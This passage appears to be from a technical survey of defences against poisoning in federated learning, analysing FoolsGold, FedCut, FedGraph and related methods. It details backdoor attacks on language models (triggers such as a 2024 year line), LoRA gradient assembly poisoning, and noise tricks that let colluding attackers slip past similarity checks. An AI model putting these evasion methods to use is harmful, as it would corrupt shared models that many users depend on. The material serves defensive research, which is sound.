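DnC assumes that the attack creates the direction of greatest variance. In this example, honest clients already differ most along the second axis, and the attackers only raise the variance there from 2 to 2.24. They also move the mean towards themselves, which makes the honest clients on the other side look extreme. A filter that acts only when the variance exceeds a threshold would probably remove nobody, since the increase is 12%. It would then return the plain mean, whose error of 0.57 is less than half of DnC's 1.40.

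The filter defeats the crude attack, (−10, 0). This attack makes the first axis the direction of greatest variance, and the attackers have the two highest scores, so the output is exactly (1, 0).

A single direction also poorly describes attackers whose updates point in different directions. *FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) tested DnC on CIFAR-10 with 30 Byzantine clients out of 100 and similar data across clients. DnC's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 31.8% when the attackers sent independent random noise, and to 29.5% when they split into four groups with a different shift for each. One likely reason is that the false updates pointed in many directions, so some lay close to the mean along the direction the server checked. But DnC did even worse, at 11.9%, against A Little Is Enough, in which all attackers send the same vector.

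Later filters have stronger statistical guarantees but require more computation than a median or trimmed mean, because they measure how the updates vary together. Splitting the parameters into K groups reduces the computation but increases the amount of data needed by a factor of √K, and the HIDRA attack exploits this kind of split. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares five estimators. Two tolerate a high share of Byzantine clients, but their error grows faster than necessary with the number of parameters. Another, based on generative adversarial networks, is usually easier to compute in high dimensions but also has a suboptimal error rate. The paper leaves open whether one method can combine an optimal error rate, efficient computation and the best possible breakdown point.

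### FoolsGold and excessive resemblance

A server can compare clients' updates and flag clients whose updates are too similar. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) uses this idea in a defence called FoolsGold. The defence is designed for an attacker who can register any number of false clients, so honest clients may not be the majority.

Their opening experiment shows that an attacker may need only two false clients. Ten honest clients each held the images of a different handwritten digit, and the attacker wanted the model to read 1s as 7s. With one false client, the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misread 96.2%, because only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s.

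FoolsGold assigns a weight to every client in each round:

1. The server adds up all the updates that a client has sent so far. Two colluders' updates may differ in a single round because they train on random samples, but their totals should point the same way.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. It can restrict the comparison to the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
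3. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other client, vᵢ.
4. It "pardons" clients that resemble a more suspicious client. If vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, it multiplies client i's similarity to client j by vᵢ/vⱼ.
5. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and divides the results by the largest of them. The least suspicious client therefore scores 1.
6. It converts each score a into a weight, with anything below 0 becoming 0 and anything above 1 becoming 1:

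weight = ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5

The last formula pushes scores towards the extremes, so a score below about 0.38 gives a weight of zero and one above about 0.62 gives full weight. Without this step, an attacker could make up for small weights by adding more clients. In a test with 990 false clients and 10 honest ones, the attack succeeded without the formula and failed with it.

FoolsGold doesn't require the number of attackers to be known, but it does need honest clients to differ from one another. It also needs every class to appear in at least one honest client's data, since otherwise the model couldn't learn that class.

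In the running example, FoolsGold gives both attackers a weight of zero because their updates are identical. But it also gives zero to honest clients 1, 2, 4 and 5, because clients 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, as do clients 4 and 5. Only honest client 3 has a nonzero weight, so the server outputs its update, (0.8, 0). The error is 0.20, the smallest so far of any robust rule against this attack, but only because client 3's update happens to be near the honest mean. FoolsGold would discard the same four honest clients even without attackers.

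The example exaggerates this problem because two parameters leave little room for clients' updates to point in different directions. In a large model, unrelated updates have cosine similarities near zero. To test how much overlap in data FoolsGold could tolerate, Fung and colleagues varied the share of data that clients drew from all classes instead of just one. With five attackers and ten honest clients, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time for every mixture, on both digits and photographs of faces. Even when honest clients drew from the same data, randomness in training made their updates differ. However, these attack success rates don't show how much influence honest clients lost.

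On a dataset of network traffic, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with a lone attacker. When Fung and colleagues switched off the pardoning step on the same dataset, errors on the targeted class rose even though the attack was failing, which suggests that the server was suppressing honest clients' updates.

Fung and colleagues also compared FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which they gave the true number of attackers. Multi-Krum failed once attackers made up more than a third of clients, while FoolsGold still worked with nine attackers against ten honest clients. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there was no second attacker sending similar updates. They therefore combined it with a Multi-Krum rule that removes one update. The combination stopped five colluders and a separate lone attacker at the same time, which neither defence could do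 alone.

FoolsGold compares every pair of clients, which limits it to moderate numbers of clients. Fung and colleagues' prototype needed less than 1.5 seconds for 50 clients, which form 1,225 pairs, but 10,000 clients form about 50 million pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also cites the memory the server needs to store the models as a limit. The server has no history to compare when phones take part only once or when an attacker registers new clients for every round.

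### Noise that makes colluders look different

Attackers who know about FoolsGold can make their updates differ without losing their combined effect. Fung and colleagues described the basic method, in which two attackers who want to send the same harmful update a first agree on a random vector ζ. One then sends a + ζ and the other sends a − ζ. The two updates still add up to 2a, but they may point in very different directions.

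In the running example, let a be (1, −2) and ζ be (2, 1). The attackers send (3, −1) and (−1, −3), which are perpendicular. The plain mean is still (1, −0.57), but FoolsGold now gives full weight to the attacker at (−1, −3) and zero to everyone else, including the other attacker. The output is (−1, −3), with an error of 3.61, and the first parameter moves backwards. This happens because FoolsGold gives more weight to clients whose updates differ more from the others, and this attacker's update differs more than any honest client's.

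Fung and colleagues responded by comparing clients only on the most important parameters. Attackers want to add noise to parameters that don't affect the attack, such as those for the black borders of digit images. When FoolsGold compared all parameters, the noisy attack succeeded. When it compared only the most important 10% or fewer, the attack almost always failed. At around 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders too, and the model's accuracy fell.

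The filter depends on knowing which parameters matter. In the one-layer classifiers used in most of the experiments, a parameter's size shows how strongly it affects the output. For deep networks, Fung and colleagues considered only the output layer and left better measures to future work. An attacker could also spread noise over parameters that do matter, though this would make the attack less precise.

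In their other attack, colluders calculate how similar their own update histories are, send harmful updates only when the similarity is below a chosen limit, and otherwise send noise. FoolsGold detected and removed the poisoned updates when the limit was above 0.27. With a limit of 0.01, the attackers needed at least ten false clients for each honest client with data on the targeted class. Fung and colleagues concluded that a knowledgeable attacker with enough clients could defeat FoolsGold, and suggested comparing random subsets of parameters to make its behaviour harder to predict.

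In *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*, Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues extended the noise trick to a coordinated attack with larger groups. The attackers divide into groups of four and train on 1s labelled as 7s. Each group creates two perpendicular noise vectors, N₁ and N₂, and its four members use N₁, N₂, −N₁ and −N₂ respectively. The similarity between any two of these vectors is either 0 or −1. Each member scales up its noise vector enough to dominate the comparison, then replaces the least important 10% of its gradient with it.

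They tested this on handwritten digits with 40 clients that held similar data. Without noise, FoolsGold stopped 12 attackers. The table shows the results as they increased the noise. Each success rate is based on 20 runs. The noise scale is the size of the noise relative to the average size of the attacker's gradient values.

| Noise scale | Attack success against FoolsGold | Average rounds until the model misread every one |
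|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 168 |
| 90 | 95% | 115 |
| 100 | 100% | 53 |
| 110 | 100% | 36 |

More noise also made successful attacks faster. This fits the small example. Once the attackers look very different from everyone else, FoolsGold accepts them and also takes weight away from honest clients, who now seem suspiciously similar to each other. Attacks with more attackers needed less noise.

The noise is so large that the server can also use it to help find colluding clients. Siriwardhana and colleagues' modified defence computes the average magnitude of the values in each update and splits the clients into two clusters, high and low. If the average of the high cluster exceeds that of the low one by more than a threshold ratio, the server removes the high cluster. Otherwise, it uses FoolsGold.

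This defence succeeded in every run with 12 attackers, noise scales from 80 to 120 and a threshold of 1.5 or lower. With a threshold of 2 and a noise scale of 100, it succeeded in only 5% of runs, because the server usually fell back on FoolsGold. But low thresholds can slow training. Against attackers who added no noise, training took 107 rounds on average with a threshold of 1.1, compared with 68 for FoolsGold alone. Siriwardhana and colleagues warn that too low a threshold can also make the server remove honest clients. They suggest adjusting the threshold in every round but leave this to future work.

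The defence also has a weakness that the tests don't cover. Attackers can shrink their whole updates until the magnitudes look normal, without changing any cosine similarity. In the running example, the attackers' updates (3, −1) and (−1, −3) have an average magnitude of 2, and the modified defence would remove both attackers and honest clients 1 and 5, whose average is 1.6. If the attackers send half of each vector, their average magnitude falls to 1, and the server removes only honest clients 1 and 5. But shrinking also weakens the harmful part of each update, so the attack might need more rounds or more clients.

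### Cutting the client graph

FoolsGold uses only each client's similarity to its closest match. A client graph records the similarity of every pair, so colluders might appear as a tightly connected group even if no single pair looks unusual.

The simplest graph joins two clients when their cosine similarity exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.99, the running example has one group of three clients, made up of the two attackers and honest client 5, whose similarity to them is 0.997. The other four clients have no edges. A server that trusts the largest group would output (1.07, −2), with an error of 2. A server that removes the group as colluders would output (0.95, 0.5), with an error of 0.50. Both choices assume that a group is either entirely honest or entirely Byzantine, which isn't true here.

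FedCut replaces the fixed limit with a smooth similarity:

similarity of i and j = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2h²)

This is 1 for identical updates and falls towards 0 as the distance grows beyond the width h. The server then looks for a partition of the clients into groups with the lowest total cost, where each group's cost is

similarity between the group and everyone else / total similarity of the group's members to all clients

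This is the normalised cut, which researchers first used to divide images into regions. Minimising only the numerator would often split off a single client with weak edges. Dividing by the group's total similarity penalises such a split. FedCut sums this value over all rounds so far, so a group of clients who consistently act together is easier to separate than clients who resemble each other in only one round.

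To find the partition, the server scales the similarity table by each client's total similarity and computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the result. If the graph consists of c groups with no edges between them, exactly c eigenvalues equal 1. If a few weak edges join the groups, c eigenvalues are still close to 1 and the next one is clearly lower. The server estimates the number of groups from the position of this drop, which is called the eigengap. FedCut tries several widths h and chooses the one that gives the largest drop.

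Gu and colleagues illustrate this with 70 honest clients who have similar data and 30 attackers:

- Attackers who send unrelated random noise produce 31 groups, one for the honest clients and one for each attacker.
- Attackers who all send the same unusual vector produce two groups.
- Attackers who copy one honest client produce 70 groups. The copies are so close together that, by comparison, every other honest client looks isolated.

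The server normally keeps the largest group and averages its members. But if the number of groups is more than half the number of clients, it treats this as a sign of copying. It then flags every group with more than one member and cuts the flagged clients' edges before it partitions the rest. The honest client that the attackers copied is flagged too, so the server loses it along with the copies.

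In the running example, FedCut's result depends on the width. The attackers are 0.2 units from honest client 5, while all other distances between different updates are at least 1. With a narrow width, the server splits the seven clients into five groups and flags honest client 5 and both attackers as copies. If it keeps the remaining four together, it outputs (0.95, 0.5), which is slightly better than the plain mean. With a very large width, all seven clients form one group, and the server outputs the plain mean.

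The main experiments used 100 clients with similar data, 30 of them Byzantine. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 69.4%. The k-means method divides clients into two clusters and keeps the larger one.

| Attack | Krum | DnC | k-means | FedCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| Random noise | 63.5 | 31.8 | 12.6 | 65.3 |
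| A Little Is Enough | 63.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| Copying an honest client | 44.1 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| Four colluding groups | 63.3 | 29.5 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Worst of nine attacks | 9.9 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 63.1 |

FedCut's worst result is far better than any other method's worst result. The results for k-means show why estimating the number of groups matters. In a simpler test, ten honest clients and eight attackers each sent one number. K-means moved the model in the right direction in 99% of runs when the attackers formed a single group, but in only 3.5% when they formed two groups on opposite sides of the honest clients. FedCut moved it in the right direction in 99.6% of runs with two groups.

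In the table, A Little Is Enough barely harms Krum, which is puzzling because Baruch and colleagues found Krum especially vulnerable to that attack. The attack may have been weaker in this setting, so FedCut's success against it needs confirmation elsewhere. The colluders in the nine attacks also tended to be easy to detect because they sent nearly identical updates or updates far from the honest ones. None tried to imitate the normal distances between honest clients.

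FedCut's error guarantee has the same gap. It assumes that every honest update lies within a radius r of the honest mean and that Byzantine updates outside this radius are much further away. Then, with high probability, the error is of order α × r, where α is the share of Byzantine clients. Gu and colleagues argue that a single attacker inside the radius can count as an honest client, and they rely on the eigengap to find groups of attackers there. But their eigengap analysis covers only attackers whose updates are almost identical. Neither argument covers a group inside the radius whose updates are as far apart as those of honest clients.

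The calculation takes time proportional to n²d + n³ for n clients and d parameters. This is similar to Krum when d is much larger than n, as is usual when the clients are organisations. For millions of phones, Gu and colleagues suggest an approximate method that they haven't yet applied.

### When honest clients look like colluders

FoolsGold and FedCut make nearly opposite assumptions about honest clients. FoolsGold assumes they differ from one another and treats clients that agree as suspect. FedCut assumes they form the largest group and treats clients outside it as suspect, except when the members of a small group are unusually close. Which assumption is safer depends on the clients' data, which the server can't inspect.

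FoolsGold could mistake several branches of one hospital, taking part as separate clients, for a single attacker with several accounts. The branches have similar patients and equipment, so their updates may keep pointing the same way. FedCut could fail if honest clients form several communities, such as speakers of different languages. If 70 honest clients fell into five groups of 14, then 30 colluders who sent the same vector would be the largest group. The server would discard every honest client and train only on the attackers' updates.

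When Gu and colleagues made clients' data more uneven, FedCut's accuracy on pictures of clothing fell by no more than 3%, while the trimmed mean's average accuracy under attack fell from 74.9% to 55.4%. This is encouraging, but they used a Dirichlet split, which doesn't create the separate communities that would make the graph hard to partition correctly.

Comparing pairs of updates restricts attackers even when they deliberately make their updates differ. For a rough calculation, suppose that honest updates in a large model all lie at a distance R from their mean, in unrelated directions. If colluders only have to stay at the same distance, they can all send one vector, which moves their average by the full R. If they also have to look as unrelated to one another as honest clients do, their deviations must be perpendicular, and the average of f perpendicular vectors of length R has length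 R/√f. For 20 colluders, this is only 0.22R, because most of each update has to be noise that cancels out across the group.

Now suppose that the server has to tolerate groups of honest clients with similar data, whose deviations from the mean have a cosine similarity of p. Colluders can be equally similar, and their largest average shift rises to

R × √((1 + (f − 1)p) / f)

For 20 colluders, this is 0.38R if p is 0.1 and 0.72R if p is 0.5. Allowing for more similarity among honest clients makes comparing clients less effective against attackers, but a stricter limit removes more honest clients.

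Keeping a history of each client's updates helps if the attackers' noise changes from round to round, because the noise then cancels out of each client's total while the shared push builds up. But attackers can reuse their noise. If one always adds ζ and another always subtracts it, the noise builds up in each client's total and still cancels when the two clients' updates are added together. To the server, these would look like two clients whose data differ consistently, as honest clients' data often do.

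### A proposed graph audit

In July 2025, Cai and colleagues presented the graph-based attack GRMP and suggested a defense. The server would build a client graph and run a graph neural network on it, much as the attackers' encoder does, to look for suspicious patterns. One example is a clique, a group in which every client has an edge to every other, with only loose connections to the main group of honest clients. The server would give the clique's members lower trust scores and reduce their weight in the average.

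The paper proposes this audit but doesn't test it. It also doesn't specify how to turn patterns into trust scores or how to train the network to recognize suspicious groups. A network trained on simulated attacks might miss colluders who behave differently.

Reducing a client's weight is less drastic than removing the client, so a false accusation would do less harm. But like FoolsGold and FedCut, the audit must still distinguish colluders from honest clients whose data happen to be similar. This would be especially hard in Cai and colleagues' experiment, which had four honest clients and two attackers. A clique of two attackers is a single edge, and any two honest clients with similar data could produce the same pattern.

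## Do graph defences work for language models and networks without a server?

Cai and colleagues' 2025 graph audit was only a sketch, but two later papers built and tested graph-based defences for language models. Both report removing most colluders with few false alarms. Comparing clients is harder with language models, because clients usually send LoRA updates, which a server can easily compare in the wrong way. In networks without a server, the difficulty is that no participant sees everyone's updates.

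### Two matrices and their product

A LoRA update changes the model only through the product of its two small matrices, B and A. Many systems check and average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, but multiplying the two averages doesn't give the average of the products.

Suppose each matrix holds a single number. One honest client sends (1, 3) and another sends (3, 1), so each would change the model by 3. The server averages each position and gets (2, 2), which changes the model by 4.

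An attacker can exploit this by sending (3, 3). Each number matches one that an honest client sent, so separate checks accept both, but their product is 9. Both averages become 2.33, so the model changes by 5.44.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, call this gradient assembly poisoning. The attacker looks for two matrices that each resemble honest ones but whose product pushes the model towards a chosen target, and repeats this over many rounds. A single malicious client can carry out the attack. On LLaMA-13B, it lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, from 0.83 to 0.71, while the answers still looked coherent on the surface.

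A server can avoid this by comparing products, and it doesn't have to build the large matrices to do so. The inner product of two clients' changes, which is what cosine similarity needs, equals

trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and the trace is the sum of the diagonal. At rank 8, both brackets are 8-by-8 matrices, however large the layer is. Dong and colleagues accept that such checks are feasible but note that existing systems typically avoid them to keep processing simple.

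The server needs to check the same quantity that it averages. If it compares products but averages the matrices separately, an attacker can pass the check and still distort the update. Suppose honest clients send (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the attacker sends (−1, −3). All three products are 3, but the separate averages are 1 and 0.33, so the model changes by only 0.33.

### FedGraph

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, start from FoolsGold's premise that colluders' updates are unusually alike, but FedGraph doesn't penalise resemblance directly. It describes each client's position in a client graph and keeps the majority whose positions are alike:

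1. The server computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates and draws an edge between two clients if it exceeds 0.8.
2. It gives each client a "fingerprint" of three numbers. Degree centrality is the number of edges the client has. Betweenness centrality adds up, over all pairs of other clients, the share of shortest paths between them that run through this client, so it is high for a client that links two separate groups. Closeness centrality is 1 divided by the client's total distance to all the others along the graph's edges.
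3. It groups the fingerprints with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves the remaining points out. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one.
4. Clients outside the cluster get a weight of zero. The others get weights in proportion to how firmly they belong to it, scaled to add up to 1.

As described, the first step compares the LoRA parameters that clients upload and not their products, so FedGraph could miss gradient assembly poisoning.

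Chen and colleagues show the fingerprints from two patterns they observed, each with four attackers and six honest clients. In one, every attacker had edges to the other three, while the honest clients had no edges. The honest clients therefore all had the fingerprint (0, 0, 0) and formed the majority cluster. This is an elegant way to handle diverse clients, because those that resemble no other client still get the same fingerprint.

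In the other pattern, all six honest clients had edges to one another, so each had five edges, while each attacker had three. That doesn't fit the claim that honest updates are more dispersed. FedGraph could still separate the groups because the honest group was larger.

The majority rule fails in the running example, where both liars send (1, −2). With a limit of 0.8, the liars and honest clients 4 and 5 are all connected to one another, honest clients 1 and 2 share an edge, and honest client 3 has none. If the server rounds the minimum cluster size down to four, it keeps the group with both liars. With equal weights, it outputs (1.03, −1.75), an error of 1.75, compared with 0.57 for the plain mean. However, updates with only two parameters exaggerate similarity, and this lie isn't a backdoor.

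### What FedGraph stopped

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on three language models with about seven billion parameters each: LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. There were ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and the attackers poisoned half of their own training data. The five attacks used different triggers:

- BadNets inserts one odd word at a random place in the prompt.
- MTBA inserts any one of three triggers.
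- CTBA activates the backdoor only if all three triggers appear.
- Sleeper adds a line that gives the current year as 2024.
- VPI opens the prompt with a phrase about a particular topic.

The table shows the attack success rate on prompts with the trigger, as a range over all five attacks and all three models.

| Attackers' goal | Plain averaging | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers | 7–92% | 0–4% |
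| Refusing harmless requests | 21–91% | 0–18% |
| Answering harmful requests | 28–57% | 0–21% |
| Wrong sentiment labels | 51–76% | 29–50% |

According to the paper's abstract, attack success rates under FedGraph are consistently below 10%, but this isn't true of the last row or of several individual results in the two rows above it. The last row may be less bad than it looks, because the rate under FedGraph was also between 30% and 50% without the trigger. The trigger therefore had little effect, and some of the answers counted as successes may be ordinary mistakes or correct labels.

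On the hostile-answer task with LLaMA, FedGraph caught 95.5% of attackers on average and excluded 2.3% of honest clients. Chen and colleagues compared it with two older defences that cluster updates directly. FLAME groups updates by direction, then clips them and adds noise. FreqFed compares low-frequency patterns in the weights. FLAME caught 8% to 31% of attackers, depending on the attack, and excluded 40% to 61% of honest clients. FreqFed did about as badly.

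A more informative comparison used HDBSCAN without the graph, on updates that the server had compressed with principal component analysis. Attacks on the hostile-answer task succeeded 25% to 78% of the time, compared with 0% against FedGraph. This suggests that the graph fingerprints add protection beyond what the clustering algorithm provides.

It is less clear which part of the fingerprint matters. Removing betweenness lowered the detection rate from 95.5% to 84.5%, while removing either degree or closeness lowered it to about 91%. Chen and colleagues suggest that attackers act as bridges between honest groups. But every client had a betweenness of zero in both patterns for which they list fingerprints, and removing a value that is the same for every client can't change the clusters. Betweenness may vary in other rounds, or the drop may be partly due to chance.

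FedGraph's results also depend on the similarity limit. Raising the limit from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of attackers caught from 85% to 96% and reduced the share of honest clients excluded from 8.3% to 2%.

The paper's measurements of normal performance are hard to interpret. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens (words or word pieces) a model is choosing among, so lower is better. It was 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 with plain averaging. Guessing evenly among all of LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so something was seriously wrong with either the model trained with plain averaging or the measurement. FedGraph did better than the alternatives, but the results don't show that it preserved a useful model.

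### Few attackers and uneven data

Like FoolsGold, FedGraph is weak against a lone attacker. With one attacker among ten clients, it caught the attacker only 30% to 40% of the time and excluded 8% to 14% of honest clients. Missing the attacker did little harm in these tests, because a lone attacker's average success rate was only about 10% even against plain averaging. With three attackers, FedGraph usually caught 73% to 80% of them, but it caught only 17% in the Sleeper attack. The Sleeper backdoor then worked 34% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

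Chen and colleagues varied how much clients' data differed by dividing the training texts among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller α gives a more uneven split.

| Split | Attackers caught | Honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, very uneven | 85.3% | 5.0% |
| α = 0.5 | 93.6% | 2.8% |
| α = 10 | 98.3% | 1.0% |
| α = 100 | 98.3% | 0.7% |
| Identical distributions | 91.8% | 3.0% |

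FedGraph's weakest result was against Sleeper in the most uneven data split, where it caught 56% of attackers and excluded 15% of honest clients, although the backdoor still never worked. Under plain averaging, the attacks' average success rate was 56% in the most uneven split and 66% with identical distributions, which doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that uneven data makes the attacks stronger.

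These splits also test a narrow kind of difference between clients. Chen and colleagues sorted texts into five categories by length, so a client counted as unusual if its texts were especially long or short. As with FedCut, the tests don't show what would happen if honest clients formed several separate communities.

### Could AugMP get past FedGraph?

FedGraph relies on attackers' updates being unusually similar, whereas Cai and colleagues designed AugMP to keep the similarity of false updates within the range found among honest ones. Neither paper tests its method against the other's. FedGraph's tests also measure whether a backdoor works, while AugMP is designed to lower accuracy in general.

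This difference could affect detection. The backdoor attackers in FedGraph's tests train on the same triggers and target answers, which gives their updates a common direction. AugMP's attackers share only the aim of raising the model's error, and each can start from a different vector. If their final updates are no more alike than honest ones, FedGraph has no obvious basis for excluding them.

But AugMP limits an update's combined similarity to all the others, and that total can be normal even when one of the similarities is very high. If two attackers sent nearly identical updates that were unlike everyone else's, AugMP's check might accept them while FedGraph drew an edge between them. Plots of each update's average similarity can't show whether this happens, so a test would have to measure the similarity between the attackers' updates.

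Backdoor attackers could also disguise their agreement with the noise trick that defeated FoolsGold. Suppose their updates share a push of length 1, and each adds noise of length r at right angles to the push and to the others' noise. The cosine similarity between two attackers is then

1 / (1 + r²)

This falls to 0.8 when r is 0.5, so noise slightly more than half as long as the push would remove the edges between attackers. The attackers would then have the same fingerprint as honest clients, (0, 0, 0), in the pattern where honest clients had no edges, but they would still stand out in the other pattern. Chen and colleagues considered attackers who evade detection by using fewer clients or less poisoned data, both of which weaken the backdoor, but they didn't test added noise.

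Cosine similarity also ignores length, and FedGraph as described doesn't shorten long updates. Chen and colleagues report that when attackers doubled the size of their updates, the shared model broke down and repeated "2024 2024". They consider this a drawback of the attack because a broken model exposes the backdoor, but an attacker who only wants to lower accuracy would have succeeded.

### Relating more than two clients at once

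The second defence for language models, by Li and colleagues, replaces the graph with a hypergraph, in which one hyperedge can join any number of clients. It works in five steps:

1. The server multiplies each client's LoRA matrices and subtracts the current shared model's product. A neural network compresses the result, together with what the server remembers of the client from the last round, into a short vector.
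2. Each client gets a hyperedge that contains itself and its s nearest neighbours. With seven clients there are seven hyperedges, and a client can belong to several.
3. The server passes messages along the hyperedges. It averages the vectors in each hyperedge and transforms the result with learned weights, then gives each client the transformed average of all the hyperedges it belongs to. After several repetitions, a client's vector reflects its groups as well as itself.
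4. From these vectors, a decoder tries to predict which clients belong to which hyperedges and which pairs of clients share one. The server trains the whole network to reduce the prediction errors and to keep clients' vectors steady between rounds.
5. It adds up three quantities for each client: the two prediction errors and the change since the last round, each divided by the median over all clients. A client with n training examples and a total of ζ gets a weight proportional to

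n × exp(−ζ/τ)

where τ sets how sharply the weight falls. If τ is 1 and the three quantities count equally, a client at the median in all three has a total of 3. A client with twice the median in all three has a total of 6, and its weight is only 5% as large.

This method avoids the first LoRA problem because it compares products. But the server then averages the separate matrices, so the attacker who sent (−1, −3) would look honest and still cancel most of the update. Li and colleagues don't test such an attack.

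The server builds every hyperedge from distances between pairs of clients, so the hypergraph, like AugMP's graph, contains no information beyond pairwise comparisons. Message passing may combine that information more usefully.

The method also has no robustness guarantee. Li and colleagues analyse only its running time, and nothing ensures that attackers will be harder to predict than honest clients. In the running example with s = 2, the two liars and honest client 5 are one another's nearest neighbours, so all three of their hyperedges contain the same three clients. Such a regular group should be easy for a decoder to reconstruct, which would give the liars high weights.

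The tests used Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 1.2 billion. The table compares the defence's average accuracy over 50 rounds, in per cent, with that of the best of three older defences (Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust) and that of an ordinary graph autoencoder without hypergraph message passing.

| Model and dataset | Best older defence | Graph autoencoder | Hypergraph |
|---|---|---|---|
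| Qwen2.5, AG News | 88.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.2, AG News | 90.2 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5, Yahoo! Answers | 60.4 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2, Yahoo! Answers | 65.5 | 66.3 | 66.5 |

The hypergraph came first in every row, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points over the older defences and 0.3 to 1.4 over the graph autoencoder. Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, so differences this small could be partly chance. The improvement was larger in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the categories. It was 27% to 54% lower than with the graph autoencoder. Lower entropy means that the model chooses a category more decisively, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that the choice can still be wrong.

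The weights given to each client are better evidence. On AG News, with five honest clients and two attackers, the method reduced both attackers' weights to about zero and kept them there, while every honest client kept a stable, positive weight. FoolsGold also suppressed both attackers, but it gave one honest client almost no weight for most of the training. Multi-Krum sometimes gave an attacker a weight of 0.2.

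It is unclear what kind of attack produced these results. Li and colleagues don't name the algorithm that chose the false updates or say whether it was AugMP, which their paper cites. They also don't compare their method with FedGraph.

On a few Yahoo! Answers topics, including sports and politics, an older defence produced a model with lower perplexity. Li and colleagues suggest that lowering a client's weight can also discard useful knowledge about a topic that few clients cover.

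### Two graphs when there is no server

In decentralised learning, clients send their models to neighbours, and each client averages what it receives. The communication graph shows which clients can exchange models. It can differ from the similarity graph, which shows which clients' updates are alike. For example, a rural clinic might exchange models only with two nearby hospitals, although its patients most resemble those of a clinic at the other end of the country.

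Betweenness therefore means different things in the two graphs. In FedGraph, a client with high betweenness sends updates that resemble those of two otherwise separate groups, whereas in a communication graph it is a client that information has to pass through, whatever its own updates look like.

FedGraph and the hypergraph method both need every client's update in one place, so they can't run unchanged in a network without a server. There, each client can compare only its neighbours' updates, and most of those neighbours may be malicious even if most clients in the network are honest. If 6 of 20 clients are malicious and an honest client has three randomly chosen neighbours, the chance that at least two of them are malicious is about 22%.

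False updates also take time to spread. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, model a backdoor like an infection:

next infection = (1 − λ) × weighted average of the infection at the client and its neighbours + newly injected infection

Honest clients don't inject the backdoor, and their training on clean data weakens it at a rate λ. Malicious clients keep injecting it and have a λ of zero. Each extra step from a single attacker multiplies the resulting upper bound on a client's long-run infection by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.3, the value in Pan and Tang's tests, the bound for a client three steps away is about half the bound for a direct neighbour.

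The rank correlation between the predicted order of infection and the backdoor's actual success at each client was 0.49 for a text classifier and 0.68 for an image classifier. This means that the model put roughly 75% and 84% of pairs of clients in the right order. The prediction is useful for deciding which clients to check first, but not for predicting exactly how badly a client will be affected.

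### Testing a neighbour's model

Some attackers disguise their updates well enough to pass any check on the whole vector. In Pan and Tang's text experiment, attackers imitated honest updates in the main body of the network, which holds over 80% of its parameters, and put the backdoor in the first and last layers. Distance and cosine similarity both mostly reflected the main body, where the malicious updates looked honest.

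Pan and Tang therefore have some clients run each neighbour's model on private test inputs and look for three signs of a backdoor:

- **Confidence about nonsense.** A clean model should be unsure about random input, while a backdoored one may jump to the attacker's chosen answer. The score is the model's highest class probability multiplied by 1 minus its normalised entropy, and the auditor takes the worst result over several inputs. With five classes, an even spread scores 0 and a 90% preference for one class scores about 0.64.
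- **Reaction to small disturbances.** The auditor adds noise to the model's internal representation of an input and measures how much the prediction changes. This targets attackers who train their models to appear unsure about random inputs, since doing so should create abrupt changes elsewhere.
- **A few extreme neurons.** A faint trigger needs large weights to change the answer, so a few neurons may respond much more strongly than the rest. Kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has rare extreme values, measures this.

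For each of the three measures, the auditor calculates how far each neighbour lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation. It adds the three distances to get z and updates its trust in the neighbour with a running average of exp(−z), which is 1 for a neighbour at the median on all three measures and about 0.05 when z is 3. Trust starts at 0.5, and the auditor ignores neighbours whose trust is 0.4 or lower.

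Because audits take time, each auditor checks only some of its neighbours in a round. It favours those it trusts but periodically checks those it has neglected, so an honest client that looked odd once can regain trust. A client with permanently unusual data may not, because the score penalises any distance from the median.

### Where to put the auditors

Only a fifth of the clients audit their neighbours in this design. Each ordinary client gives its own model a weight of 0.5, neighbouring auditors 0.45 and other neighbours 0.05. The design therefore places auditors so that, as far as possible, every client is next to at least one. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, it also favours hubs and clients with high betweenness. The scheme depends on the auditors being honest, and an attacker who took over one at a hub would gain a lot of influence.

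Pan and Tang prove a bound on the average squared gradient over T rounds with n clients:

O(1/√(nT)) + O(1/(T(1 − ρ)²)) + O(qC²/(1 − r)²)

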